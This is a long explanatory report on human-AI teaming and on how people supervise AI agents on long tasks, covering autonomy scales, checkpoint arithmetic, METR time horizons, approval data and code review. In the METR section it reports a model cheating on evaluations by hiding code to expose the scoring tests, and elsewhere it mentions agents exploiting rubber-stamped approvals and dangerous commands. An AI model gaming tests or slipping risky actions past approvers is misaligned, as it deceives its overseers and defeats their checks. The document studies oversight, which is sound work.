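Once a company has assigned responsibility in this way, its AI teammate is much like one of Shneiderman's supertools in that respect. Those who make the function reply therefore concede a good deal to the other side. The two sides still disagree about design, namely how much initiative the system should take and how closely it should follow its user, and about whether the word "teammate" misleads people.

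Those who use the function reply do not always keep to it, either. At Yan's highest level, the AI has a lasting persona and its own view of what counts as knowledge. In one of Yan's examples, it blends into a student group as an ordinary member so that the others can practise leading a team. Yan acknowledges the ethical problem if the students don't know it is an AI. But an AI can serve a function without passing for a classmate, and companies that call their agents coworkers invite a similar doubt.

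### One maintenance system, two designs

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, compares the two designs using a project in the chassis division of a German carmaker, with about 1,500 staff. The project introduced predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to find machines that need attention before they break down. When readings crossed certain thresholds, the software warned the plant operator, who had to decide whether the warning mattered. During testing, the software produced many false alarms, and each warning meant a trip to the machine. The operator also had to negotiate repair times and consult specialists.

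Herrmann imagines a version of this system as a powerful tool. The operator would read its output and draw his own conclusions about the state of the plant. The company would train him to use it but plan no meetings about its warnings. This would take little effort to organise and would suit technicians, who are used to mastering their machines. It also depends on the tool being reliable. If it isn't, the operator may be left alone with a system too complex for one person to understand.

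In the teammate version, the system would join the maintenance meeting, explain why it had issued a warning, suggest repairs and discuss the options. The staff would no longer have to tell each other what the system had said. They would regularly review its performance and negotiate over which jobs it could take on, such as scheduling repairs or choosing the crew. Herrmann thinks that giving it more of these jobs would save managerial work but increase the risk of losing control. He insists that people must make the final decision and be responsible for it, and that taking part in a conversation does not give the system the social status of a colleague.

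The false alarms make it hard to choose between the tool and the teammate. With the tool, the operator has to investigate every alarm. A teammate could list the readings that set off the alarm during the meeting, which might save him the trip. But it could also explain a false alarm so fluently that it persuades people at the meeting to repair a working machine.

A second company in Herrmann's chapter, a pump manufacturer, dealt with an imperfect system differently. Its machine learning software flagged unusual readings from customers' pumps but did not always show what was wrong. Data analysts and service technicians worked out the reasons together, as a team that discussed the AI but did not include it. They then added what they learned to an older rule-based program, which could show staff exactly which rule had triggered an alarm.

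This arrangement complicates the argument that people should be spared the work of coordination. The technicians and analysts did all the coordination themselves, and Herrmann reports that the technicians learned about data analysis while the analysts learned about pumps. An AI teammate that explained every alarm itself might save them effort but also keep them from learning. But the manufacturer could afford to employ both kinds of specialist, while staff at a small firm might have nobody to puzzle over the alarms with.

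Herrmann's tool and teammate are both thought experiments. He interviewed four people at the carmaker, but nobody there built the two versions or compared their results. He describes his conclusions about organizational effort as hypotheses.

### What the studies of "teams" studied

The case for AI as a teammate would be stronger if experiments showed that AI teammates worked. Many experiments have studied human-AI teams, but it is often unclear what "team" means in them.

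Hughes and Habli, who work at the University of York, looked into this in July 2026. They searched three databases for the phrase "human-AI team" in papers from before April 2025, and narrowed 552 results to 53 papers that reported 54 experimental studies. They coded what each person and each AI did, for example whether they managed others, gave advice or solved a problem with a known answer. They also coded six features of each team as a whole. These were the kind of interdependence, whether members could swap roles, who led, how communication flowed, where members were, and how long the team lasted. Location and duration were hard to interpret for software, so they grouped the studies by the other four features. Five clusters contained at least three studies each:

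| Cluster | Studies | How the members work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI suggests, then one person decides | Labelling photographs of dog breeds |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members in different roles work as a unit | A human pilot and photographer fly a simulated mission with an AI navigator |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person leads and one AI does what the person can't do alone | Cooking in a video game where each controls part of the kitchen |
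| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI share the lead and do the same job | Scoring goals in the video game Rocket League |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members share the lead and do the same job | Agreeing on answers to a quiz |

In a third of the studies, the "team" was one person with an assistant. The assistant typically made a recommendation and the person made the decision, though the person could have done the whole task alone. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how such an AI is more than a simple tool. Across all the studies, the AI gave advice in 32 and managed others in only two.

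They also calculate that applying the definition strictly would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, or 46 per cent. In 18 of these the AI was an assistant, and in the other seven it did the same job as the people and so had no unique role. This total is probably the origin of the claim in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* that nearly half of the experiments concerned an assistant, though assistants alone account for a third. The strict reading also excludes a system that passes the ball and shares the lead in Rocket League, because it is too similar to its partner. Yet that system seems more like a teammate than one that labels photographs, which may be a reason to change the definition rather than discard the study.

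The review's first author did the coding alone, and the search left out papers that used related terms such as "human-autonomy teaming", which covers much of the tradition that Klein and colleagues helped to build. The review classes a team as long-term if its task would belong to a lasting job in real life, even if the experiment was short.

In September 2026 Shi and colleagues at Lehigh University examined a different ambiguity, how many people a "team" contains. They selected 86 papers from a map of 419 and read them in full. In 27, one person worked with one AI. Only 23 studied several people working as peers with an AI among them. The rest included workplace procedures, classes, reviews and papers whose arrangement was unclear. Yet 14 of the 27 papers with one person and one AI used team terms, such as "teamwork" and "coordination", to describe their results or claims.

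Two medical studies illustrate the problem. In one, endoscopists looked at videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, physicians and nurses in simulated intensive care worked in teams of four with an AI agent. A review could include both under "human-AI teams in medicine", but only the intensive care study can show whether AI helps clinicians coordinate, because the endoscopists worked alone.

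Shi and colleagues chose their papers to expose such differences, so their counts don't measure how common each arrangement is in the field. Their categories also required considerable judgment, and two of the coders had put only 9 of 16 shared papers in the same category before disagreements were resolved. Still, reading the full text mattered. Of 74 papers that had looked like direct evidence about people working with AI, 36 turned out to be something else, such as theory or a study that could only help explain a mechanism. Two language models that worked from titles, abstracts and similar information could not replace that reading. All four of their runs agreed on the arrangement in 59 cases, but 20 of those answers contradicted the full-text reading.

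Judging by the two reviews, there is much less evidence for AI teammates than one would expect from the number of papers. A company that sells an invoice agent might cite an experiment in which people labelled pictures more accurately with AI advice. That experiment isn't evidence about an agent that sends emails and posts entries, because its AI only gave advice. It also doesn't show that a finance department will coordinate better, because it involved one person at a time. The same limits apply to critics of agents. An experiment in which people followed bad advice about dog breeds doesn't show that an agent which asks good questions will make a poor colleague.

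The "ad hoc dependency" studies come closer to what teaming researchers have in mind, since the members had different roles and relied on each other throughout. But most of these studies took place in simulations or games, and the team usually broke up after a single task. The search for the York review ended about six months after Anthropic opened its beta of computer use, too early to capture much about agents that work for hours. Newer research, such as Google's study of an agent in working teams, is more relevant, but the same questions apply: whether the AI acted or only advised, how many people had to coordinate, and who could see what the AI produced. Only 20 of the 86 papers in the Lehigh audit were specific about who could see the AI's output.

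## How control is shared when an agent carries out a long task

Those who want AI to be a tool and those who want it to be a teammate both want people to be able to see what an agent is doing and redirect it. On a task that takes hours, people's ability to do this depends largely on when the agent pauses for their input and how much of its work they can still undo.

### The working loop

An agent repeats a short cycle until it judges the job complete. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reduces this cycle to two lines of code. The program executes the next step as long as the AI model decides to continue, so the model chooses both what to do next and when to stop.

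For the accountant's invoices, the cycle might look like this:

1. Goal: The accountant asks the agent to reconcile the month's invoices. She or her IT department has already set its permissions. It can read the mailbox and write draft entries in the ledger, for example, but cannot reach the company's bank account.
2. Plan: The agent divides the work into parts, perhaps one for each group of suppliers. If the product shows her this plan and waits, she can correct it before anything happens.
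3. Reading: The agent takes a picture of the screen or opens a file, and interprets what it finds.
4. Action: It chooses one thing to do, such as clicking a button, typing an amount or sending an email. The program can hold certain kinds of action until she approves them.
5. Check: It reads the screen again to see whether the action worked, and may try again if it did not.
6. Next action: It goes back to reading and acting until it judges that the books agree.

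While the agent is working, she can interrupt it. She can also take over the mouse, sort out a difficult invoice herself and hand the work back. Afterwards, she can undo whatever is still reversible.

Each of these interventions has a drawback. Permissions protect her while she is asleep, but she has to set them before she knows what the agent will encounter. Approving a plan takes a few minutes, but a plan written before the agent opened the mailbox won't cover the supplier that changed its name last week. Approving every action gives her the most precise control but leaves her little time for anything else. She can interrupt or take over only if she is watching or something alerts her.

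The agent's own check can't replace hers. The agent can easily confirm that the ledger saved an entry, but if it misread the supplier's name the first time, it may well make the same mistake when it checks.

### What is left of direct manipulation

A computer-use agent often works with visible objects, small steps and reversible actions, which are the three conditions of direct manipulation. But the person who delegates to the agent may not have all three.

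Visible objects are the feature best preserved, because the agent uses the same windows and buttons as the accountant, and she can watch it open an invoice and type in the amount. She can't see how it interpreted the invoice, though, so if it has read 1,860 as 1,360, the screen shows an ordinary entry. She also has to be looking, and nobody can follow 16 screens. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of researchers at OpenAI were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

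An agent may still work in small steps, clicking one button at a time, but an accountant using it gives a single instruction and gets back the month's accounts reconciled. An agent that can write code may not take small steps either, since one short script can change a thousand entries.

Some actions are harder to reverse than others. The accountant can delete a draft entry. She can usually correct a posted entry with a second one, which leaves both in the record. But once an email has reached a supplier, all she can do is send another to explain. If the company has paid the wrong supplier, she has to ask for the money back and hope the supplier cooperates.

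Even reversible actions become harder to undo as the work goes on. Suppose the agent decides at step 40 that two suppliers are the same company. By step 140, dozens of matches may depend on that decision, and undoing step 40 alone won't correct them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) leaves open how an agent should handle a requested change that triggers a cascade of others.

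Designers can give users back some of the control that an agent takes away. Someone dragging a file across the screen sees where it will land before letting go. An agent can offer a similar preview by saving an email to a supplier as a draft instead of sending it. The draft can still be changed or deleted, but someone has to read it, and the agent may have to wait for their decision.

### What checkpoints save

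Being able to go back matters in a long task because even rare errors accumulate. Suppose the reconciliation takes 150 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose also that errors are independent, that a single error spoils the result, and that the agent never notices its own errors. The chance of a flawless run is then 0.99 to the power of 150, or about 22 per cent.

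If the accountant checks only the finished ledger and has the agent start again whenever she finds an error, she will need about 4.5 runs on average, or about 677 steps (150 ÷ 0.2215).

Now suppose she checks the work after every 30 steps, never misses an error, and can send the agent back to the last good point. Each block of 30 steps has a 74 per cent chance of being right, so it takes 30 ÷ 0.74, or about 40.6 steps on average, to get a good one. The five blocks together take about 203 steps. Other intervals give these averages:

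| Check after every | Steps the agent runs | Checks the accountant makes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 152 | 152 |
| 10 steps | 166 | 17 |
| 30 steps | 203 | 7 |
| 50 steps | 248 | 5 |
| 150 steps (the end) | 677 | 4.5 |

Checking every 30 steps instead of only at the end saves 70 per cent of the agent's work and adds about two checks. The accountant also reviews 203 steps in total instead of 677. Checking every ten steps instead of every 30 saves much less additional work and more than doubles the number of checks. Checkpoints help more on longer tasks. A 300-step task would take the agent about 6,100 steps on average with a check only at the end, but about 406 with a check every 30 steps.

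The benefit shrinks quickly when she misses errors. Suppose she still checks every 30 steps, but catches only some of the faulty blocks and lets the rest through for good:

| Faulty blocks she catches | Steps the agent runs | Reconciliations without error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 203 | 100% |
| 80% | 189 | 71% |
| 50% | 172 | 44% |
| None | 150 | 22% |

Poor checking makes the agent look more efficient because it redoes less of its work. Judging agents only by how quickly they finish would therefore favor those whose errors go uncaught.

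Irreversible actions limit the benefit in another way. Suppose ten of the 150 steps are emails to suppliers. The agent has about a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten right, and checking them after they are sent cannot raise it. If the accountant reads each email before it goes out and catches four in five of the faulty ones, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. She should therefore check emails and payments before the agent sends them, even if she leaves the ledger until afterwards.

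Real agents depart from the assumptions in both directions. They correct some of their own errors, and some errors do no harm, so 22 per cent may be too pessimistic. But errors also come in groups. An agent that misunderstands a supplier's discount will probably make the same mistake on every invoice from that supplier, and again each time it restarts the task.

Test results suggest that repeated failure of this kind is common. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the research institute METR, describes an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR tried it repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Restarting would never have worked on the tasks it always failed, so a checkpoint in such tasks is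 useful only if the person adds something the agent lacks, such as an explanation of the discount.

### Levels by who controls the program

Researchers have proposed several scales for how much control people give up to an agent. Mitchell and her colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, rank systems by how much of the program's course the model decides. The invoice examples below are additions to their scale:

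| Level | What the model decides | An invoice program at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Summarises each invoice |
| Router | Which ready-made path to follow | Sorts invoices into "matched" and "doubtful" |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including the tool and its inputs | Chooses what to search for in the ledger |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, and whether to go on | Works through the month until the books agree |
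| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing and running new code | Writes its own matching software and runs it |

Their main claim is that risks to people grow as people cede more control. To support it, they collected descriptions of agents from surveys, case studies, news articles and other sources, and sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then considered how higher levels of autonomy affect each value.

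Some risks come from the language model and are present at every level, but autonomy amplifies them. A false statement in a summary misleads its reader, but a multi-step agent can also base later actions on it. Other risks come from what an agent can access. An agent that manages someone's affairs needs their contacts and calendar, so it can leak more. At the first four levels, developers control what code the system can use and can block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open security holes that its developers did not foresee.

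Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that benefits such as efficiency can grow too. But they find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they recommend semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. They cite a nuclear false alarm, which they date to 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake. The case is good evidence for an independent human check before an irreversible action, but weaker evidence on whether people need to control the steps leading up to it.

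The main problem with the scale is that it ranks programs by how they work, while harm depends more on what they can access. Suppose one agent writes and runs a matching script on a sealed copy of the ledger, while another cannot write code but has a ready-made function for sending payments. The table rates the first as fully autonomous and the second one level lower, although most companies would worry more about the second.

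Mitchell and colleagues have a partial answer, because elsewhere in the paper they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". The sealed script would not meet that definition, which makes their conclusion much easier to accept. But safety then depends on the constraints, and an agent's level of autonomy is a poor guide to what those are. The paper also analyses what people have written about agents, and makes a plausible case that risk rises with autonomy, but it does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

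Another approach is to separate permission from autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does this with a five-level scale. At the first level an agent can only observe, and at the second it can only analyse and propose. At the third it can act once a person or an equivalent outside check confirms the action. At the fourth it can act alone within set limits, and at the fifth it can pass some of its authority to other agents. Under this scheme, a company could permit an agent to work on both payments and the ledger, but let it only prepare payments while posting small ledger entries on its own.

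### Levels by what the user does

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, of the University of Washington, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a choice, separate from the agent's capabilities and tools. A program that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot of autonomy but can do little, while a much more capable agent may have less autonomy because its designers make it ask before each action.

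To show this, they take one computer-use agent and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and describe five versions of the product:

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked, and may suggest actions | Plan and direct all the work |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and results, or take over at any time |
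| Consultant | Leads, and asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the work or request changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve or reject, and supply passwords |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues class OpenAI's Operator, despite its name, as a product for collaborators. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, has adopted the five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. The labels can have different meanings in other scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, includes one in which the "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng's scale the consultant is the person and the agent leads.

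This scale is more useful for the accountant, because she can see from each level what she will be able to do at nine o'clock and at noon. But it classifies the role a product offers, which may not be the role a person takes. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading is in effect only an observer. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping, and worry that an agent with aims of its own could exploit it to win approval for risky actions. A product's level doesn't show how often users actually intervene, so answering that question requires evidence about their behavior.

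A single level is also too coarse to describe a long task. The accountant might only observe while the agent matches routine invoices, but approve its emails and collaborate with it on a disputed bill. Labeling the whole system "approver" level would hide that nobody approves the matches.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent operates, and that the developer renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. Evaluators would find this level by running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding more and more human involvement until it succeeded often enough. But this test makes the level depend partly on capability. An agent that never consults anyone and gets the ledger wrong would fail the unassisted round and so could not qualify for the highest level, even though its user would have no more control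 over it than over an agent that succeeded.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known evidence about long tasks comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent.

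A 12-hour horizon therefore means that an agent would probably complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that it can work alone for 12 hours. When it succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as four minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), about three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate is 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

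The difficulty is partly a shortage of long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR (2026) notes that, in the current set, it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and used estimates for the rest.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is safer than its estimates of the horizons themselves. One reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Another, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes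 to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Cheating emerged as another problem in June 2026. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests METR would use to score it. According to Metavert, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. The cheating also weakens the case for checkpoints, because the calculation above assumes that an agent makes honest mistakes and does not try to get around the check.

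METR published a further update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evidence on capabilities that could speed up AI research, which its full title describes as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage by *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

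These figures have more basic limits for somebody deciding whether to let an agent do the bookkeeping unsupervised. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times know little about the project beforehand, like new hires. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including computer use, and found similar growth but very different horizons, so a figure for software can't be applied to invoices. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself admits very few of its tasks are "punishing". On METR's tasks, an agent can often try again after a failure, which it cannot do with a payment.

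A 50 per cent success rate is also a very low standard for accounts. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, and Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that its figure for Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Roughly speaking, if the error rate were constant, as in the checkpoint example, an agent that completed half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

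Agents perform less well on real work than on the benchmark. iXBT reports OpenAI's finding that by November its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Naam estimates from such company data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague requests and faulty software. Part of the gap may come from how people measure task length, since an expert who knows a project can be much faster than METR's newcomers. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

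Agents can now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person most of a day, and the range is growing fast. They are not yet reliable enough on such tasks to work without checks.

### When the work outlasts the user's attention

High automation and high control could still go together, as on Shneiderman's chart, if the accountant controlled the points at which the agent's work affects anybody else. She would not have to watch it all night. The agent could work on a copy of the ledger, without access to the bank, and leave its emails in a drafts folder. In the morning it would show her the matches in blocks, with each invoice beside its order and payment, and she would accept each block or send it back. The matching would be almost fully automatic, but nothing would reach the books or a supplier without her approval. This arrangement would remain possible with more capable models because,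 as Feng and colleagues argue, designers can make a capable agent stop and ask.

The best reply is that this works because invoices are unusually easy to check. An invoice either matches a payment or it doesn't. If the agent had spent the night researching whether to change suppliers, the accountant might have to repeat much of the research to check its answer. Holding back emails until she approves them may also waste the whole night if the agent needs an answer from a supplier in Singapore before it can continue.

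She also depends on the agent, or whoever set its rules, to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues concede that this is hard. A request for a missing invoice may look harmless but alert a supplier to a dispute the company wanted to keep quiet. Involving her more doesn't always help. Feng and colleagues point out that if the material is too complex for her to understand, her corrections may introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

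Both answers are right about some tasks, and which one applies depends less on the length of the task than on the effort of checking the work. If a block of work takes an hour to do and a minute to check, and its consequences can wait until it has been checked, then a longer task only needs more checks, and the accountant can keep control of a very long one. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, she has to choose between supervising closely, which gives up most of the automation, and trusting the agent, which gives up most of the control. For those tasks, the old scale on which more automation means less control is still a fair description. We can't tell from METR's horizons how many long tasks are of this kind, because METR chose tasks that a program can score automatically.

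## How closely people supervise agents, and what happens when agents overstep

An accountant who can pause her agent, read its drafts and reject its entries is in control only if she does these things. The best evidence on whether people do comes from programming, where people first used agents heavily and software records approvals, interruptions and reviews.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code, the company's own agent for programmers, and on a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude Code normally asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

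People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

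The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In October 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat. It rose gradually, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks part of the increase came from users' growing trust and ambition. The data end in early 2026 and may understate how long agents run now.

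Approval figures don't show whether a programmer who stops approving each step has lost control of the agent or changed how she supervises it. She may have tired of the requests, switched them off and stopped watching, in which case she will learn of a mistake when something breaks. Or she may let the agent work while she follows what it is doing, tests the result and steps in when it goes wrong.

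Anthropic favors the second explanation because interruptions rise along with automatic approvals. This is suggestive but not strong evidence. When the agent has to ask for approval, a user can stop it by refusing. When approval is automatic, she has to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if people were paying less attention overall. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Some interruptions also have little to do with supervision. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent, while in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns.

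People were also less involved in more complicated work. With agents that customers had built, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. The true figures are probably lower, because Anthropic used Claude to identify human involvement and it sometimes found involvement where there was none.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Klein and colleagues would probably approve, since they wanted automation to share the work of coordination. But the data do not show whether it asked at the right moments, and an agent that misreads an invoice and shows no sign of doubt will not ask about it.

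### What an approval is worth

Giving up step-by-step approval would matter more if it worked well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. To test how people respond to harmful requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

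Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only six that auto mode would have let through. In this test, requiring human approval as well as the automated check would therefore have added little, stopping 943 commands instead of 937.

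The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose company's database is at stake. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used these figures to justify making auto mode the default in August.

Its evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and what triggered a flag. In a blog post of August 8, Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but he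 pointed out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

The same users who approved nearly every request rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them. A rejection suggests that the user read the plan, even if she rejected it only because she had a better idea. People may supervise better when they have something meaningful to judge. The accountant would probably learn more from a plan, or from thirty matched invoices, than from 150 approval requests.

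An automated check would not replace her either. Anthropic designed auto mode to catch actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and entering 1,360 instead of 1,860 in a ledger is none of these.

### When agents write more than people can review

Programmers have a second chance to catch mistakes before a change goes into a shared program. The change's author usually submits it as a pull request, which colleagues can examine and comment on. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

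| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer had roughly doubled after ten months, but not all of that was due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and removed the effects of company-wide changes, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. They treat even that estimate as uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools.

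The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without commenting. If the review percentages and the growth in volume are measured from roughly the same starting point, people were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that no human reviewed had grown about ninefold.

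The problem was the amount of code. Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI's code more than their colleagues'. By the end, the company labeled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. These were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same person in the same month, and they drew slightly more comments.

Measured quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged into its programs fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Pull-request authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that a merge rate means less once reviewers have become more lenient. Counting reversals also misses slow damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands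 any longer. Perhaps many of the lost human reviews had caught little, or perhaps the harm has yet to appear; the study does not show which. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its productivity gain is probably larger than average.

Findings from open-source software are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code made 67.5 per cent of these AI-assisted pull requests. Those with little ownership got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work.

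*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organizations. Reviewers looked at about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. But the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. An average across all users could therefore look reassuring even while the work of those who produce the most with agents is reviewed the least.

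### What people mean by control

Users also disagree about what they should supervise. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two Reddit communities that became active on January 30, 2026. One discusses OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own computer, and the other Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mainly watch.

The study covers 865 posts and 1,868 comments up to February 6. Shi and DiFranzo combined each post with its direct replies, which gave them 698 usable threads. They then used topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to sort the threads into three topics. One analyst read the typical words and threads for each topic and matched it to a theme about oversight:

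| Theme | OpenClaw community | Moltbook community |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 54.6% | 20.1% |
| Delegating and using tasks | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| Reliability and risks of execution | 10.9% | 79.0% |

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that OpenClaw's users and Moltbook's audience both talk about human control but mean different things by it. The users want permissions, spending limits and ways to undo an action. The audience wants to know who is really speaking, whether to trust a post and who is responsible for it.

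This distinction is useful, but the percentages support it only weakly. The most common words in the three topics include "openclaw" and "moltbook", so the method could be expected to tell the communities apart. "Control", "permission" and "approve" are not among the top ten words of any topic, and the label "reliability" is odd for a community said to care mainly about trust and identity. The conclusion depends more on the researchers' reading of the threads than on the statistics, and it describes about a week of conversation. Still, the accountant and her manager could easily have the same misunderstanding. She might think the agent is under control because it can't make payments, while he worries that suppliers believe its emails come from her.

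### A database deleted during a freeze

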